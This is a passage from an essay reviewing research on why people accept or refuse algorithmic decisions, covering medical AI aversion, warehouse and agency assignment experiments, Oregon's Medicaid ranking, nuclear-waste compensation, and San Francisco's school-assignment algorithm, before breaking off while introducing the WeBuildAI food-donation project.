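*Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) found that people were less willing to use automated medical care than human care and would pay less for it. They were also less sensitive to differences in performance between automated providers than between human ones, so greater accuracy would increase acceptance of a machine less than acceptance of a doctor.

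Longoni and colleagues attribute this to *uniqueness neglect*, the concern that an AI is less able than a human to take account of a patient's characteristics and circumstances. In their tests of this explanation, resistance was stronger among people who saw themselves as more unusual. It disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when participants were choosing for someone else, and when the AI supported a human doctor's decision instead of replacing it.

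Planners always choose for others, so the finding about such choices should worry them. If it carries over to public decisions, planners may not feel the families' concern at all, and may mistake it for a general fear of technology.

Critics reanalysed the data and argued that people preferred the human only when the two providers had performed equally well, and clearly preferred the AI when they knew it had the better record. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision*, replied that they had only claimed resistance with all else equal, as one attribute that people weigh against others. A sound recommendation can therefore overcome the resistance if it offers enough extra accuracy. But patients want a correct diagnosis from either provider. A timetable has no equivalent correct answer, and a family that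 disputes its objective has little reason to care how accurately the software pursues it.

### Workers who received their tasks from a machine

Many of the experiments above use vignettes, short descriptions of situations that participants imagine themselves in. Participants have no real wages at stake, and they may misjudge how they would react to a real boss. *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai, Dai and colleagues, 2022) reports a 15-day experiment in a warehouse belonging to the Chinese retailer Alibaba, where workers collect products from the shelves according to "pick lists". Half the workers received their lists from a person, and the other half from a machine that appeared to use an algorithm. The same rule assigned the lists in both groups, so only the apparent source differed.

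The workers who dealt with the machine rated the assignment process as fairer by about one standard deviation (0.94 to 1.02), and they picked 15.56 to 17.86 percent more efficiently. The effect lasted beyond the first day, and a second experiment with different workers gave similar results. Americans who were given a hypothetical version online also judged the algorithm fairer. The fairness effect therefore has the same direction in the vignettes and the field study, although in the warehouse it is several times the meta-analysis's average of 0.27.

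That gap may be an overestimate, as is common when small experiments find large effects. UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap* reports that the main experiment had only 50 workers, though it recorded nearly 4,500 pick lists. It also reports that workers had previously taken printed lists from a pile on a table, so the experiment introduced a human distributor as well as a machine. The gap may therefore reflect dislike of a person who could have been playing favourites more than appreciation of the algorithm. The largest productivity gains came from workers who were more sensitive to fairness, which fits either explanation.

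*Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports an experiment at Peru's national environmental enforcement agency, where legal analysts prepare cases against firms. The experiment varied both which cases analysts received and whether an algorithm or managers assigned them. The agency's algorithm solved a version of the knapsack problem, choosing and ordering cases to complete as much as possible within each analyst's capacity. It drew up lists for all the analysts. The agency then erased the lists of a randomly chosen control group and asked managers to distribute those cases as they saw fit. The final sample had 95 analysts and 1,405 cases.

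Analysts who were assigned cases by managers finished about 40 percent of them on time, about 5 percentage points more than analysts who were assigned cases by the algorithm. The evidence for this gap is weak, since the estimate without adjusting for case and analyst characteristics is 4.3 points with a standard error of 4.5. The researchers' permutation test, which reshuffles who got the algorithm to see how often chance produces such a gap, gives a p-value of 0.07. Managers also had fewer analysts to look after than usual, which may have helped them assign cases more carefully.

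Ferreira and Cermeño León think the managers did better because they gave complex cases to experienced analysts and knew things the records left out, such as who wrote well and who was reliable under pressure. The agency had just hired dozens of temporary staff, some of whom the algorithm placed before anyone knew their names. The data come from administrative records, so they do not show whether analysts thought their lists were fair. But an analyst who had never handled a mining case would have been right to complain that the algorithm did not take this into account.

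People can therefore prefer a human source for two different reasons. In the warehouse, the assignment rule was identical, so only the workers' beliefs about it could differ. In Peru, the human managers may have been using better information. When people say they would trust a planner more than a program, it helps to ask what they think the planner knows before trying to change their minds.

### How a good result makes a decision look fair

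People judge an algorithm partly by how its result affects them. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, ran an online experiment in which participants rated an algorithm as fairer when its prediction was in their favour. This effect outweighed the drop in ratings when an algorithm was described as very biased against particular demographic groups. Its size varied with participants' education and gender, and with how the developers had built the algorithm. The researchers call this "outcome favorability" bias and warn that any system that uses feedback from users to evaluate fairness has to allow for it.

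In San Francisco's school survey, parents whose school got their first-choice opening time were far more satisfied than other parents. If the district had asked whether the process was fair, some of the same gap would probably have appeared, even though the process was the same for everyone. To separate people's opinions of the process from their reactions to the result, a district can compare fairness ratings among people who got similar results, or ask about fairness before anyone knows their result.

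Calling this a bias may be too harsh on people who get unfavourable results. A woman who has never missed a payment and is refused a loan has evidence about whether the algorithm works that a successful applicant lacks. Successful applicants also have less reason to look for mistakes, so their high ratings deserve at least as much suspicion as the low ratings from people who were refused.

The source of a decision can also change how much a bad result hurts. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) set up a workplace inside the video game Minecraft. The 382 workers each had three ten-minute rounds to make an iron pickaxe. After each round, a manager rated the worker as a beginner, intermediate or advanced, and these ratings paid nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents. Workers had already rated themselves on the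 same scale, so the team could tell when a manager's rating was disappointing.

| Manager | Average pay per round | Fairness compared with the human manager |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 29 cents | |
| Human with advice from the rule-based AI | 26 cents | No clear difference |
| AI following rules that humans had defined | 18 cents | No clear difference |
| AI trained on crowdworkers' ratings of game videos | 11 cents | Lower |

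The rule-based AI paid about 40 percent less than human managers did, but workers considered it just as fair and stayed just as motivated. When workers were rated lower than they had rated themselves, their fairness ratings fell sharply with a human manager but less with the rule-based AI. Dong and colleagues suggest that people see less disrespect in a judgement from an impersonal system, and warn that this could allow "silent exploitation" because employers would face fewer complaints. However, the AI that cut pay by 60 percent lowered both fairness ratings and motivation.

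The ratings suggest another explanation. Human managers rated workers as beginners 23 percent of the time, while the rule-based AI did so only 11 percent of the time. The AI saved money by rating almost everyone as intermediate. Its workers may have complained less because fewer of them received nothing, and because they couldn't see what other managers paid and so didn't know that a human would have been more generous. The participants were also mostly young men who couldn't talk to one another, whereas real employees compare payslips.

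Either way, the experiment is a reason not to treat a lack of complaints as approval. If people object less to a poor result when it comes from a machine, a lack of complaints is weaker evidence of good results for an algorithm than for a person.

### Comparing the algorithm with the real alternatives

Many studies compare an algorithm with a human expert, but a public body usually has other options, such as a fixed rule or a lottery. Johnson and Zhang (2025), in *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness*, asked a nationally representative sample of Americans about a school district that could not afford tutors for every struggling student. The district was considering an algorithm that predicts which students will have to repeat ninth grade. Each participant compared it with one randomly chosen alternative. The main results cover 4,378 people who had, or had previously had, children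 in school.

| Current way of choosing students | Parents who thought the algorithm was fairer |
| --- | --- |
| School counsellors decide | 54% |
| Parents request a tutor | 56% |
| A simple rule based on income and test scores | 61% |
| A lottery weighted by need | 81% |

Every method used family finances and school performance, so the methods differed mainly in how the district would use that information. The comparison did not hold the result completely fixed, because a lottery and an algorithm would pick different children. Most of the complaints about the lottery were about its results, since parents thought it would give tutors to students who didn't need them. These parents saw lotteries as a waste, although scholars often recommend them as a fair way to ration things.

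Parents' views of the algorithm's fairness varied widely with education and politics. Among parents with a college degree, 70 percent thought the algorithm was fairer than parents' requests, compared with 40 percent of those with no more than a high-school education. The gap between liberals (62 percent) and conservatives (32 percent) was just as large. Less educated parents were also more likely to prefer counsellors, but political views made little difference to that preference. Views did not vary consistently by race or ethnicity. The meta-analysis found more aversion to AI in highly educated countries, whereas among these parents the more educated liked the algorithm better. A national average is therefore not a reliable guide to an individual's view.

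Johnson and Zhang had expected disadvantaged parents to favour the algorithm, because earlier research suggests that counsellors and request systems serve better-off families, but they found the opposite. The parents' explanations help explain this. Nearly everyone wanted tutors to go to the students who needed them most, but people disagreed about who could recognise that need. Some valued the algorithm because it isn't influenced by who a student is. Others thought it lacked the relevant knowledge, as one conservative parent explained: "The predictive model doesn't SEE what's going on. A person does." This objection is close to uniqueness neglect, and it concerns what the procedure can take into account more than the fact that a machine carries it out.

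The participants then read that the algorithm had wrongly rated students who often changed schools as low need, because it lacked their earlier grades. Many of those students came from poorer families. Thirty-seven percent of the parents who had first called the algorithm fairer now recommended against using it. Parents with a high-school education or less were about 10 percentage points more likely to turn against it than college graduates, and those earning under $30,000 were about 8 points more likely than those earning over $100,000. The parents more likely to be affected by the error thus reacted more strongly, which fits the evidence on favourable results. A district could therefore keep majority support for a faulty algorithm as long as the fault mostly hurts a minority.

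The size of the overall drop is less informative because the researchers first asked which method was fairer and then asked which the district should use. They also described a fault in the algorithm but none in the alternatives, even though counsellors overlook students who change schools too.

A laboratory experiment shows more directly that the procedure can determine whether people respond differently to a machine than to a human. In *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025), participants privately observed a random number and reported it, and were paid more for reporting higher numbers. A human or a machine might then check the report and fine anyone caught lying. The researchers explained to some participants how the checking worked and left it ambiguous for others.

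People cheated about as much with a machine as with a human when the rules were transparent, but significantly more with the machine when the rules were ambiguous. Participants facing a machine also cheated more under ambiguous rules than under transparent ones, and under ambiguous rules they tended either to be completely honest or to claim the maximum. This is real behaviour by people who bear the consequences of a decision, although cheating an auditor is different from rejecting a timetable. A tax office that saw more false returns after automating its audits might blame the machine, when publishing the rules would solve much of the problem. Political scientists and psychologists have a broader theory of why procedures matter to people, which is best discussed with the question of who has the right to decide.

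### Finding the reason behind a particular refusal

A school board facing an angry meeting may not have time to send out four versions of a letter, but it can ask the people who object whether they would accept the timetable if the transport officer had worked it out by hand, if their own school kept its current hours, or if parents had voted on it. People can be wrong about how they would react, so their answers are weaker evidence than a randomised comparison, but they are much better than guessing their objection from a slogan.

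The board should check what each person believes about the result, since household C in the earlier example refused because it wrongly expected to lose an hour. It should also ask each objector about a version in which they gain and their neighbours lose. The mother in household A would still refuse, which would show that she was not objecting to her own result. Many people will have more than one reason and will match several rows of the table.

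| Pattern of answers | Likely reason | Fitting response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would accept the same result from a human | Doubts the software's ability, or thinks it ignores personal circumstances | Compare its record with the human's, and ask what the human knows that the data leave out |
| Would accept the same source and procedure with a better personal result | Personal loss, or a result that reveals an error | Check the case for errors, then consider compensation or a limit on individual losses |
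| Would accept the same result from a different procedure | Objects to who decided, to having no say, or to hidden rules | Publish the rules, or decide again with the missing step included |
| Refuses even when personally better off | Objects to the objective, or won't gain at others' expense | Reconsider the goals and weights |
| Accepts after learning the actual result | Was mistaken about the effects | Explain the effects on each household |
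| Refuses every version | Holds a commitment, or distrusts the institution | Ask for reasons before changing the plan |

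## When stated preferences are added up correctly and the result is still refused

The planners in the three-household city counted minutes of free time without asking the families whether minutes were what mattered. Suppose they now send out a survey asking each household to rate both timetables. They add up the ratings correctly, and the new timetable wins again. Families who still refuse it can't complain that nobody asked them, but they may object to what the survey let them say or to how the planners used the answers. Public bodies have met refusals like this when rationing health care, looking for nuclear waste burial sites, and assigning children to schools.

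### Sympathy and commitment

The mother in household A votes against her own extra hour because it would leave her neighbours worse off. *Rational Fools* (1977), Amartya Sen's critique of the assumption in economics that people always pursue their own interest, describes two ways of departing from self-interest. With *sympathy*, other people's situation affects your own welfare. A *commitment*, like the mother's, doesn't depend on your welfare. In Sen's example, if hearing about a stranger's torture makes you feel sick, your concern is sympathy. If hearing about it leaves you no worse off, but you think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, your concern is a commitment.

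Planners can put a number on sympathy. Suppose the mother hates to see her neighbours rushed, and this would cancel out 40 of the 60 minutes she gains. Her net gain is then 20, the total becomes 20 − 10 − 15 = −5, and the current timetable scores better, though one could object that this counts B's and C's losses twice. Her commitment is harder to quantify. If she would enjoy all 60 minutes and still votes no, one number can't represent both her welfare and her vote.

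Sen also told a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy lets the second choose, and the second takes the large one. When the first complains, the second asks which apple he would have taken. He says the small one, and the second boy asks why he is upset, since that is the one he got. The second boy has a point if the first would have chosen the small apple out of sympathy, because he would have enjoyed seeing his friend with the large one. But if he would have chosen it only out of good manners, then he wanted the large apple and lost it to someone with worse manners. A record of choices can't distinguish the two cases, because the first boy would choose the small apple in both.

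Sen proposed replacing the single ranking with a richer structure that includes *metarankings*, or rankings of rankings. A smoker may rank smoking above abstaining, yet think it would be better to have a non-smoker's ranking. Likewise, the mother may rank the timetables one way by her family's welfare and another way by what she thinks is fair to the street, and believe that the second ranking should decide her vote.

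The philosopher Daniel Hausman thinks this needlessly complicates the idea of preference. In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), he argues that a preference should be understood as a total comparative evaluation, which already includes every consideration the person counts as relevant, such as duties and promises. On this view, the mother prefers the current timetable, and a survey that records her as preferring the new one has measured something else.

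Hausman is right that nothing stops a preference from including a commitment. But his definition has a price, which he acknowledges: if preferences include duties, satisfying someone's preferences need not make that person better off. A planner who collects all-things-considered preferences therefore can't add them up and call the total a gain in welfare. A planner who wants a welfare total has to leave the commitments out, and then has no grounds for surprise when people refuse the result because of them. (Preferentism in AI has to deal with the same problem, as a later section explains.)

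### Trade-offs that people refuse to consider

Some people won't put a price on a commitment. The psychologist Philip Tetlock uses the term *taboo trade-off* for weighing something people hold sacred, such as a life, against something ordinary, such as money. In an experiment he and his colleagues published in 2000, participants read about a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars on a liver transplant to save a five-year-old boy or on the hospital's other needs. Participants condemned the administrator if he chose the other needs. They also thought less of him when he saved the boy after a long deliberation than when he did so at once. In another version, he could save only one of two boys. Tetlock calls this a *tragic trade-off* because both sides are sacred, and participants thought better of the administrator when he took his time.

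A survey that asks people to put a value on everything can violate this taboo without the planners noticing. In household B, the older daughter walks her small brother to school. If a form asks how many minutes of free time would make up for losing the walk, her parents may write a million or leave the box blank. An answer of a million would decide the result for all three households, while a planner who treats the blank as zero would record the walk as worthless. The parents think the question is out of place, and neither number reflects that.

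However, the taboo may be weaker than people claim. Tetlock found that many people who reject the sale of human organs soften their opposition when they learn that it would save lives that would otherwise be lost, and that the poor would get help to buy organs. Described this way, the sale trades one sacred value for another, rather than a sacred value for money. Hospital budgets often involve the same kind of trade. A million dollars not spent on the transplant may pay for nurses who keep other children alive, so taking time over the decision may be part of the administrator's job.

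### How Oregon ranked a tooth cap ahead of an appendectomy

In 1989, Oregon set up a commission of eleven members, including five physicians, to rank health services from most to least important. Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, would cover services from the top of the list until the money ran out, so that in a bad year the state could cut treatments instead of cutting people from the programme. According to DiPrete and Coffman's *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon*, the commission held twelve public hearings and about fifty focus groups, and consulted hundreds of specialists about how well treatments work. It also surveyed 1,001 Oregonians about how much conditions such as shortness of breath or hearing loss would affect overall health.

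For the draft list of 1990, the commission combined all this in a formula:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{cost of the treatment}}{\text{net benefit} \times \text{years the benefit lasts}}$$

The net benefit is how much better off the patient is with the treatment than without it, on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health). The weights for the states in between came from the survey answers. The score is therefore the cost of one year of full health, and the treatments with the lowest scores ranked highest. In 1991, the physician David Hadorn published a table of treatments that ranked next to each other. The scores in the last column below are recalculated from his rounded figures, so they differ slightly from the commission's.

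| Treatment | Place on the draft list | Cost | Net benefit | Years | Cost per unit of benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cap for a tooth with an exposed nerve | 371 | $38.10 | 0.08 | 4 | $119 |
| Surgery for ectopic pregnancy | 372 | $4,015 | 0.71 | 48 | $118 |
| Splint for a jaw-joint disorder | 376 | $98.51 | 0.16 | 5 | $123 |
| Appendectomy | 377 | $5,744 | 0.97 | 48 | $123 |

An appendectomy gives 0.97 × 48 = 46.6 units of benefit, and a tooth cap gives only 0.08 × 4 = 0.32. But the money spent on one appendectomy would pay for about 151 caps, which together give 48.3 units, slightly more than the appendectomy does. Untreated appendicitis can be fatal, as can an ectopic pregnancy, in which the embryo grows outside the womb.

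The commission abandoned the formula. DiPrete and Coffman, who worked for the state on the plan, write that the result conflicted substantially with the judgement of every member, physician or not. Very cheap, effective treatments for minor conditions, such as crooked teeth from thumb-sucking, had ranked above moderately expensive treatments for very serious ones. The commissioners concluded that the formula could measure the cost of remedying a condition but not the importance of treating it.

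Experts disagreed about the cause. Some blamed poor data and measurement errors. The data were rough. If the tooth cap's net benefit was really 0.075 and someone rounded it up to 0.08, its cost per unit of benefit would rise to $127, and the appendectomy would move ahead. But the two treatments would still rank close together. For the appendectomy to cost a tenth as much per unit of benefit as the cap, the estimate of the cap's benefit would have to be about ten times too high.

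Hadorn argued that the list would have failed even with accurate data. People feel a duty to save an identifiable person from death when they have the means, and this duty stays just as strong even when the same money would buy more health elsewhere. Hadorn called it the *rule of rescue*, a phrase he took from the ethicist Albert Jonsen. A formula that adds up small benefits until they outweigh a life does not account for this duty.

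The commission asked people how bad various conditions are, then used the answers to decide who should get treatment first. A man can truthfully say that an exposed nerve reduces his quality of life by 8 percent without agreeing that treating 151 exposed nerves should come before treating his neighbour's appendicitis. The total could therefore accurately reflect his answers and still contradict his view on rationing, which the commission hadn't asked about in that survey.

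Support for the rule of rescue may sometimes come from a failure to grasp large numbers, which psychologists call *scope neglect*. In a well-known American survey, people offered about the same amount, roughly $80, to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. Someone who is horrified by one death and can't picture 151 toothaches may be making a similar mistake. But a person can understand the numbers and still hold that no number of toothaches is as bad as a death. The difficulty for this view is that most people also accept speed limits that allow some deaths in exchange for many small savings of time. Defenders of the view might reply that nobody can name the victims of a speed limit in advance, whereas the woman with the ectopic pregnancy is already in the hospital. That reply has the uncomfortable consequence of also favouring her over people whose deaths a prevention programme would have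 avoided.

The commissioners, not Medicaid patients, refused Oregon's first list, so the case does not directly show what the affected people would have accepted. DiPrete and Coffman claim that public support for the process never weakened, but they offer no survey as evidence. The plan also extended coverage to many people who had none, which would have made it popular under almost any ranking.

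The replacement sorted treatments into seventeen categories, with those that prevent death and allow a full recovery at the top and those that achieve little at the bottom. The commissioners then moved some treatments by hand. When they returned to a formula in 2006, they gave each category a weight, such as 40 for treating fatal conditions and 20 for non-fatal ones. They multiplied that weight by scores for the condition's impact, the treatment's effectiveness and the need for medical care, and used cost only to break ties. By the State of Oregon's count, the commissioners corrected fewer than 5 percent of the items by hand under the new formula, compared with over 70 percent under the previous method.

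Hadorn thought the formula left out something people cared about, but federal lawyers objected to something it included, the survey answers. They argued that respondents might have rated life with a disability as worse than it is. The weights would then bring prejudice into the ranking and conflict with the Americans with Disabilities Act. The lawyers required the commission to remove the survey results. The commissioners did not think their method was biased, but they complied.

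### Why an offer of money reduced consent

If people refuse a recommendation because of a loss, compensation seems the obvious remedy. Economists have long argued about whether payment and duty can motivate people together, a dispute that *The Cost of Price Incentives* (Frey and Oberholzer-Gee, 1997) traces to Richard Titmuss, who claimed in 1970 that paying blood donors undermines their sense of civic duty. In their replies, Robert Solow and Kenneth Arrow both assumed that the effect of payment adds to that of altruism, so that offering money can only increase the supply of blood.

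Frey and Oberholzer-Gee asked Swiss residents whether they would accept a nuclear-waste site in their community, then asked again with an offer of yearly compensation. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), a blog post about the study, gives the results of both surveys:

| Survey | Would accept without payment | Would accept with payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 305 residents | 50.8% | 24.6% |
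| 206 residents | 41.0% | 27.4% |

Offering money halved acceptance in the larger survey, from about 155 people to 75, and cut it by a third in the smaller one. The amount offered made no difference.

A hypothetical resident puts the burden of living near the site at 5,000 francs a year, but she would bear up to 6,000 francs out of duty to the country, so she says yes. If payment adds to duty, an offer of 2,000 francs makes her even more willing, because the total of 8,000 francs exceeds the burden by more. If the offer instead makes her see the site as a business deal and removes her sense of duty, only the 2,000 francs remain, and she says no. Economists call this *crowding out*. On this explanation, payment changes the meaning of her consent from doing her share to selling her family's safety, and perhaps to taking a bribe.

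There are less flattering explanations. Residents don't seem to have been holding out for more money, since almost none of those who turned down the first offer accepted a higher one. Few said, when the researchers asked, that they took the payment as a sign that the site was more dangerous than they had thought. A stronger objection is that saying yes to a survey commits people to nothing. Some of those who first said yes may only have wanted to sound public-spirited, and the money may have given them a respectable excuse to back out.

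Hausman's account of preference can accommodate these answers. Hosting the site as a civic contribution and hosting it for a fee are different options, and a person may rank one above the status quo and the other below it. Planners therefore can't treat payment as neutral compensation for a loss, because it changes the option people are judging. In the school timetable case, household B might welcome a refund for its ten minutes if it regards them as an ordinary nuisance. The same refund might insult household C if it had agreed to lose fifteen minutes for the sake of other people's children.

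### Divisions that were provably fair and looked unfair

The Swiss residents answered a single question, whereas fair-division algorithms collect detailed preferences from everyone and guarantee that the result has certain properties. In *Algorithmic Mediation in Group Decisions*, Lee and Baykal (2017) tested how people who receive the results view these guarantees. They used Spliddit, a free website that divides rent, chores, goods and credit with methods from economics.

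Its rent feature comes with a promise that no roommate will envy another. Suppose two people share a flat that costs $1,000 a month. Ana thinks the large room is worth $600 and the small one $400, while Ben thinks they are worth $700 and $300. If Ben takes the large room for $650 and Ana the small one for $350, each pays $50 less than they think their room is worth. If they swapped, Ana would pay $650 for a room she values at $600, and Ben would pay $350 for one he values at $300, so neither envies the other. No other allocation of the rooms would help one of them without hurting the other.

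Now suppose that Ben values the large room so highly because he uses a wheelchair, which doesn't fit in the small one. The guarantee still holds, but Ben pays $300 a month more than Ana because of his disability, and she might be ashamed to accept that. The proof assumes that each roommate wants to maximise the difference between what a room is worth to them and what they pay for it. It leaves out why they value the room and whether they care what the other one pays.

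In Lee and Baykal's first study, 55 people in groups of two to five used the website to divide rent and chores in an imaginary flat, real snacks, or the credit for a guessing game that paid the group $10. Thirty percent thought their own share was less than fair, and 36 percent thought the same of the result for the whole group. In interviews, participants complained that the algorithm ignored altruism, relations within the group, and other ideas of fairness, such as giving everyone the same amount. They also found it easy to make mistakes when turning their wishes into numbers.

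People tend to call a decision unfair when it goes against them, as the experiments in the last section showed. That tendency can't fully explain these ratings, because more people objected to the group's result than to their own, but the gap is only about three people. And if two-thirds of a method's users don't call it unfair, it may be doing well, depending on how they would have judged the alternative.

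In a second study, groups divided real chores in a kitchen laboratory, either with Spliddit or by talking, and rated the divisions they had talked through as fairer. The size of this effect depended on participants' interpersonal power and knowledge of programming. Lee and Baykal suggest that discussion made people responsible for the outcome and let each group decide what fairness meant. If so, the algorithm's divisions were rated lower partly because its definition of fairness had already been chosen. Groups that talked may also have accepted whatever their most forceful member wanted and called it fair. In any case, a school district with 50,000 students is too large for the people affected to settle an allocation by talking.

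### First-choice schools and a segregated city

San Francisco's school district used an algorithm to assign children to schools before it used another to change school opening times. *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* (Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi, 2021) examines why the district gave up on the assignment algorithm. From 2011, families could rank as many schools as they liked, anywhere in the city. Siblings of current students had first priority, followed by children from neighbourhoods where schools had the lowest test scores.

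The district used a variant of the top trading cycles method. Each child points to their favourite school that still has a seat, and each school points to the child with the highest priority there. Following these pointers eventually leads to a loop. Every child in a loop gets a seat at the school they point to, the algorithm removes those children and seats, and the process repeats. Economists have proved that no other assignment would give one child a school they rank higher without giving another child one they rank lower, and that no family can gain by lying about its ranking.

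The district's first goal, however, was to reverse the racial isolation of its schools. In December 2018, the school board found that segregation had increased since the algorithm was introduced and that many parents were unhappy, and it voted to design a new system. The algorithm produced divided schools because the rankings it followed were divided by race and income, not because it failed to satisfy them. In 2017, 96 percent of the applicants with neighbourhood priority got their first choice, compared with 58 percent of the others.

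In a simple case, two schools have 50 seats each. Fifty children of one race live near the first school, and 50 of another race live near the second. Every family ranks the nearer school first, and every child gets their first choice. The result is perfect by the algorithm's standard, but both schools are completely segregated. Most of the parents might even prefer mixed schools. A father might gladly send his daughter across town if ten of her friends went too, but not alone, and he can't express that condition in a ranked list.

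In *Expressiveness, Cost, and Collectivism*, Robertson, Albiston and colleagues use the term *preference language* for the form in which people must state their wishes. They interviewed parents and community members in two neighbouring districts and found three difficulties with ranked lists. No fixed format can express every need, filling in a list takes time and information that some families lack, and adding up individual wishes is a poor way to reach a collective goal such as integration.

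Some San Francisco families couldn't use the choices the system offered. One mother said a counsellor had recommended a school three blocks uphill, although she had no car and her child had special needs. She would rank a school like that low however good its teachers were. Other parents chose schools by reputation, which sometimes meant relying on stereotypes about who went there. None of the 13 parents Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi interviewed thought they clearly understood the algorithm, and one said, "It could be bingo in the background for all I know."

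The researchers also suspect privileged families of trying to game the system, partly because applicants without neighbourhood priority listed 11.6 schools on average, compared with 5.5 for those with it. This is weak evidence, because a family with only a 58 percent chance of its first choice has an honest reason to list more schools. The researchers also concede that families with priority may have listed fewer because they were confident of getting one of their favourites.

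The algorithm had some success too. Children with priority enrolled in schools where 45.0 percent of third graders met the state's English standard, compared with 31.6 percent at their neighbourhood schools and 57.2 percent at the schools other applicants chose. By this rough measure, the choice system closed about half the gap between the neighbourhood schools and those other applicants chose. Segregation may also have risen for reasons unrelated to the algorithm, since families move house and some choose private schools, so the board's finding that the system had failed to reverse the trend does not show that the system caused it.

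It is also unclear whether the community wanted integration. Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi took the goals from the district's documents, and they note that families may not share all of them. Parents near popular schools were campaigning for a return to neighbourhood schools, though 54 percent of kindergarten applicants in 2013 had not listed their local school. The interviewees were mostly well educated, and few were low-income, Black or Hispanic parents, whose children the integration policy was meant to serve. Families used the form to rank schools for their own children, not to say what kind of school system the city should have. The district needed to know both, so it is not a full defence of the algorithm to say that it gave families what they asked for and disappointed only the board.

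### Telling a commitment from habit or self-interest

People who are attached to their routine or their advantages have an obvious reason to present that attachment as a principle. A planner who believed every such claim would never change anything, but dismissing them all would have meant ranking the tooth caps first. Asking people for their reasons helps (a later section covers how), but their answers to well-chosen pairs of cases are harder to fake.

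Swapping who gains and who loses from a plan can reveal whether an objection to it is self-interested. Some opponents of Boston's school timetable argued that parents on fixed shifts could not adjust. A planner could show them a version in which those parents' schools keep their current hours and schools in well-off neighbourhoods open at 7:15. People who object on behalf of shift workers should prefer this version to the original, even if they live in a well-off neighbourhood. Similarly, a San Francisco parent who demands a guaranteed place at the local school on principle should still want the guarantee after moving to a street where the local school is unpopular.

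*Status quo bias*, a preference for whatever is already in place, can be checked for with the *reversal test*, which the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed in 2006. When someone thinks it would be bad to move a quantity in one direction, the test is to ask them about moving it in the other. A parent who opposes opening school half an hour later should say whether half an hour earlier would be an improvement. If the parent thinks both changes are bad, they are treating the current time as the best one available and should be able to explain why. They may have a good explanation, since a family that has arranged work, childcare and a bus around 8:30 would lose by a move in either direction. That loss is real even though nobody chose 8:30 for a good reason. To separate this loss from mere habit, the planner can ask the parent about the same changes for a family that is new to the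 city and has arranged nothing yet.

To test for scope neglect, the planner changes the numbers. A commissioner who follows the rule of rescue should care more about saving two patients with appendicitis than about saving one. If she does, and still won't trade either patient for any number of tooth caps, she understands the quantities but rejects the exchange rate. Other commitments shouldn't get stronger as the numbers rise. The daughter in household B, who promised to walk her brother to school, isn't neglecting scope if she feels as bound by a promise about one morning as by a promise about five.

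Money is a less reliable test than it seems. Someone who gives in when the offer rises was probably bargaining, but the Swiss residents show that people can refuse to do something for payment that they would do for nothing. The planner therefore also has to ask whether people would accept the burden without payment. Changing the description can help too, as it did with Tetlock's organ sales. If parents reject "cutting bus costs" but accept the same plan once they learn the savings pay for classroom teachers, they objected to trading their children's sleep for money, not to the lost sleep itself.

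The planner can use these tests without deciding between Sen and Hausman, because the mother in household A will give the same answers whether her commitment overrides her preference or is part of it. A person who fails a test may still have a sound argument. For example, a wealthy parent may mention shift workers only because it helps his case, but they may still lose their jobs.

A person can also pass every test and still hold a view that deserves no weight. The federal lawyers who objected to Oregon's survey feared that the public undervalued the lives of disabled people. Someone could consistently value those lives less, and apply the same judgment to their own care if an accident disabled them, without being selfish or confused about the numbers. The lawyers' objection would still apply to that person's answers.

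## Eliciting the reasons behind people's answers

Swapping the winners and losers, or changing the numbers, tests a reason that a planner already suspects, so someone first has to find out what the reasons are. Researchers' methods range from recording which of two options people pick to interviewing them for an hour. The longer methods reveal more, but they cost more and give everyone involved more chances to make something up.

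### What a choice between two patients leaves out

In a pairwise comparison, a researcher shows someone two options, records which one they choose, and repeats this with new pairs. To turn the choices into scores, researchers often use a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{u(A)}}{e^{u(A)} + e^{u(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u(A) - u(B))}}$$

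Here *u(A)* is option A's score, and *P* is the probability that the person chooses A. When A and B have equal scores, *P* is 50 percent, and it approaches 100 percent as A's score rises further above B's. The score is often a weighted sum, like the planners' *V*, but a computer works out the weights from the person's own choices.

Suppose Maya and Tom each have to choose which of two patients should get a kidney. One is 30 and has waited two years, and the other is 60 and has waited one year. Both choose the 30-year-old, Maya because of age and Tom because of the wait. Say Maya's score for a patient falls by 0.05 for each year of age and doesn't depend on waiting time, so the younger patient leads by 0.05 × 30 = 1.5. Tom's score rises by 1.5 for each year of waiting and doesn't depend on age, so the younger patient again leads by 1.5. The model therefore gives both of them a probability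 of 1 ÷ (1 + *e*<sup>−1.5</sup>), or 82 percent, of choosing the younger patient.

Now suppose the younger patient has waited one year and the older one four. Maya's probability of choosing the younger patient doesn't change, but Tom's drops to 1 percent, because for him the younger patient is now 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 behind.

A hospital that asked only about pairs like the first would conclude that Maya and Tom agree. If it then wrote a rule favouring younger patients, Tom would object, and the hospital could cite his own answers in its defence.

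Asking about the second pair would have revealed the disagreement, but whoever picks the pairs has to suspect that age and waiting might come apart. Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, point out that there are infinitely many possible comparisons, so choosing which ones to ask about already takes a theory of what people value. (Their case for "thick" models of value, which would record why people choose as well as what, belongs to a later section.)

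### Models that vote on food donations

412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh, has volunteers carry donated food to organisations such as food pantries. Each donation could go to any of hundreds of recipients. In WeBuildAI, a project that Lee and colleagues published in 2019, donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff helped design an algorithm for choosing which organisation receives each donation.

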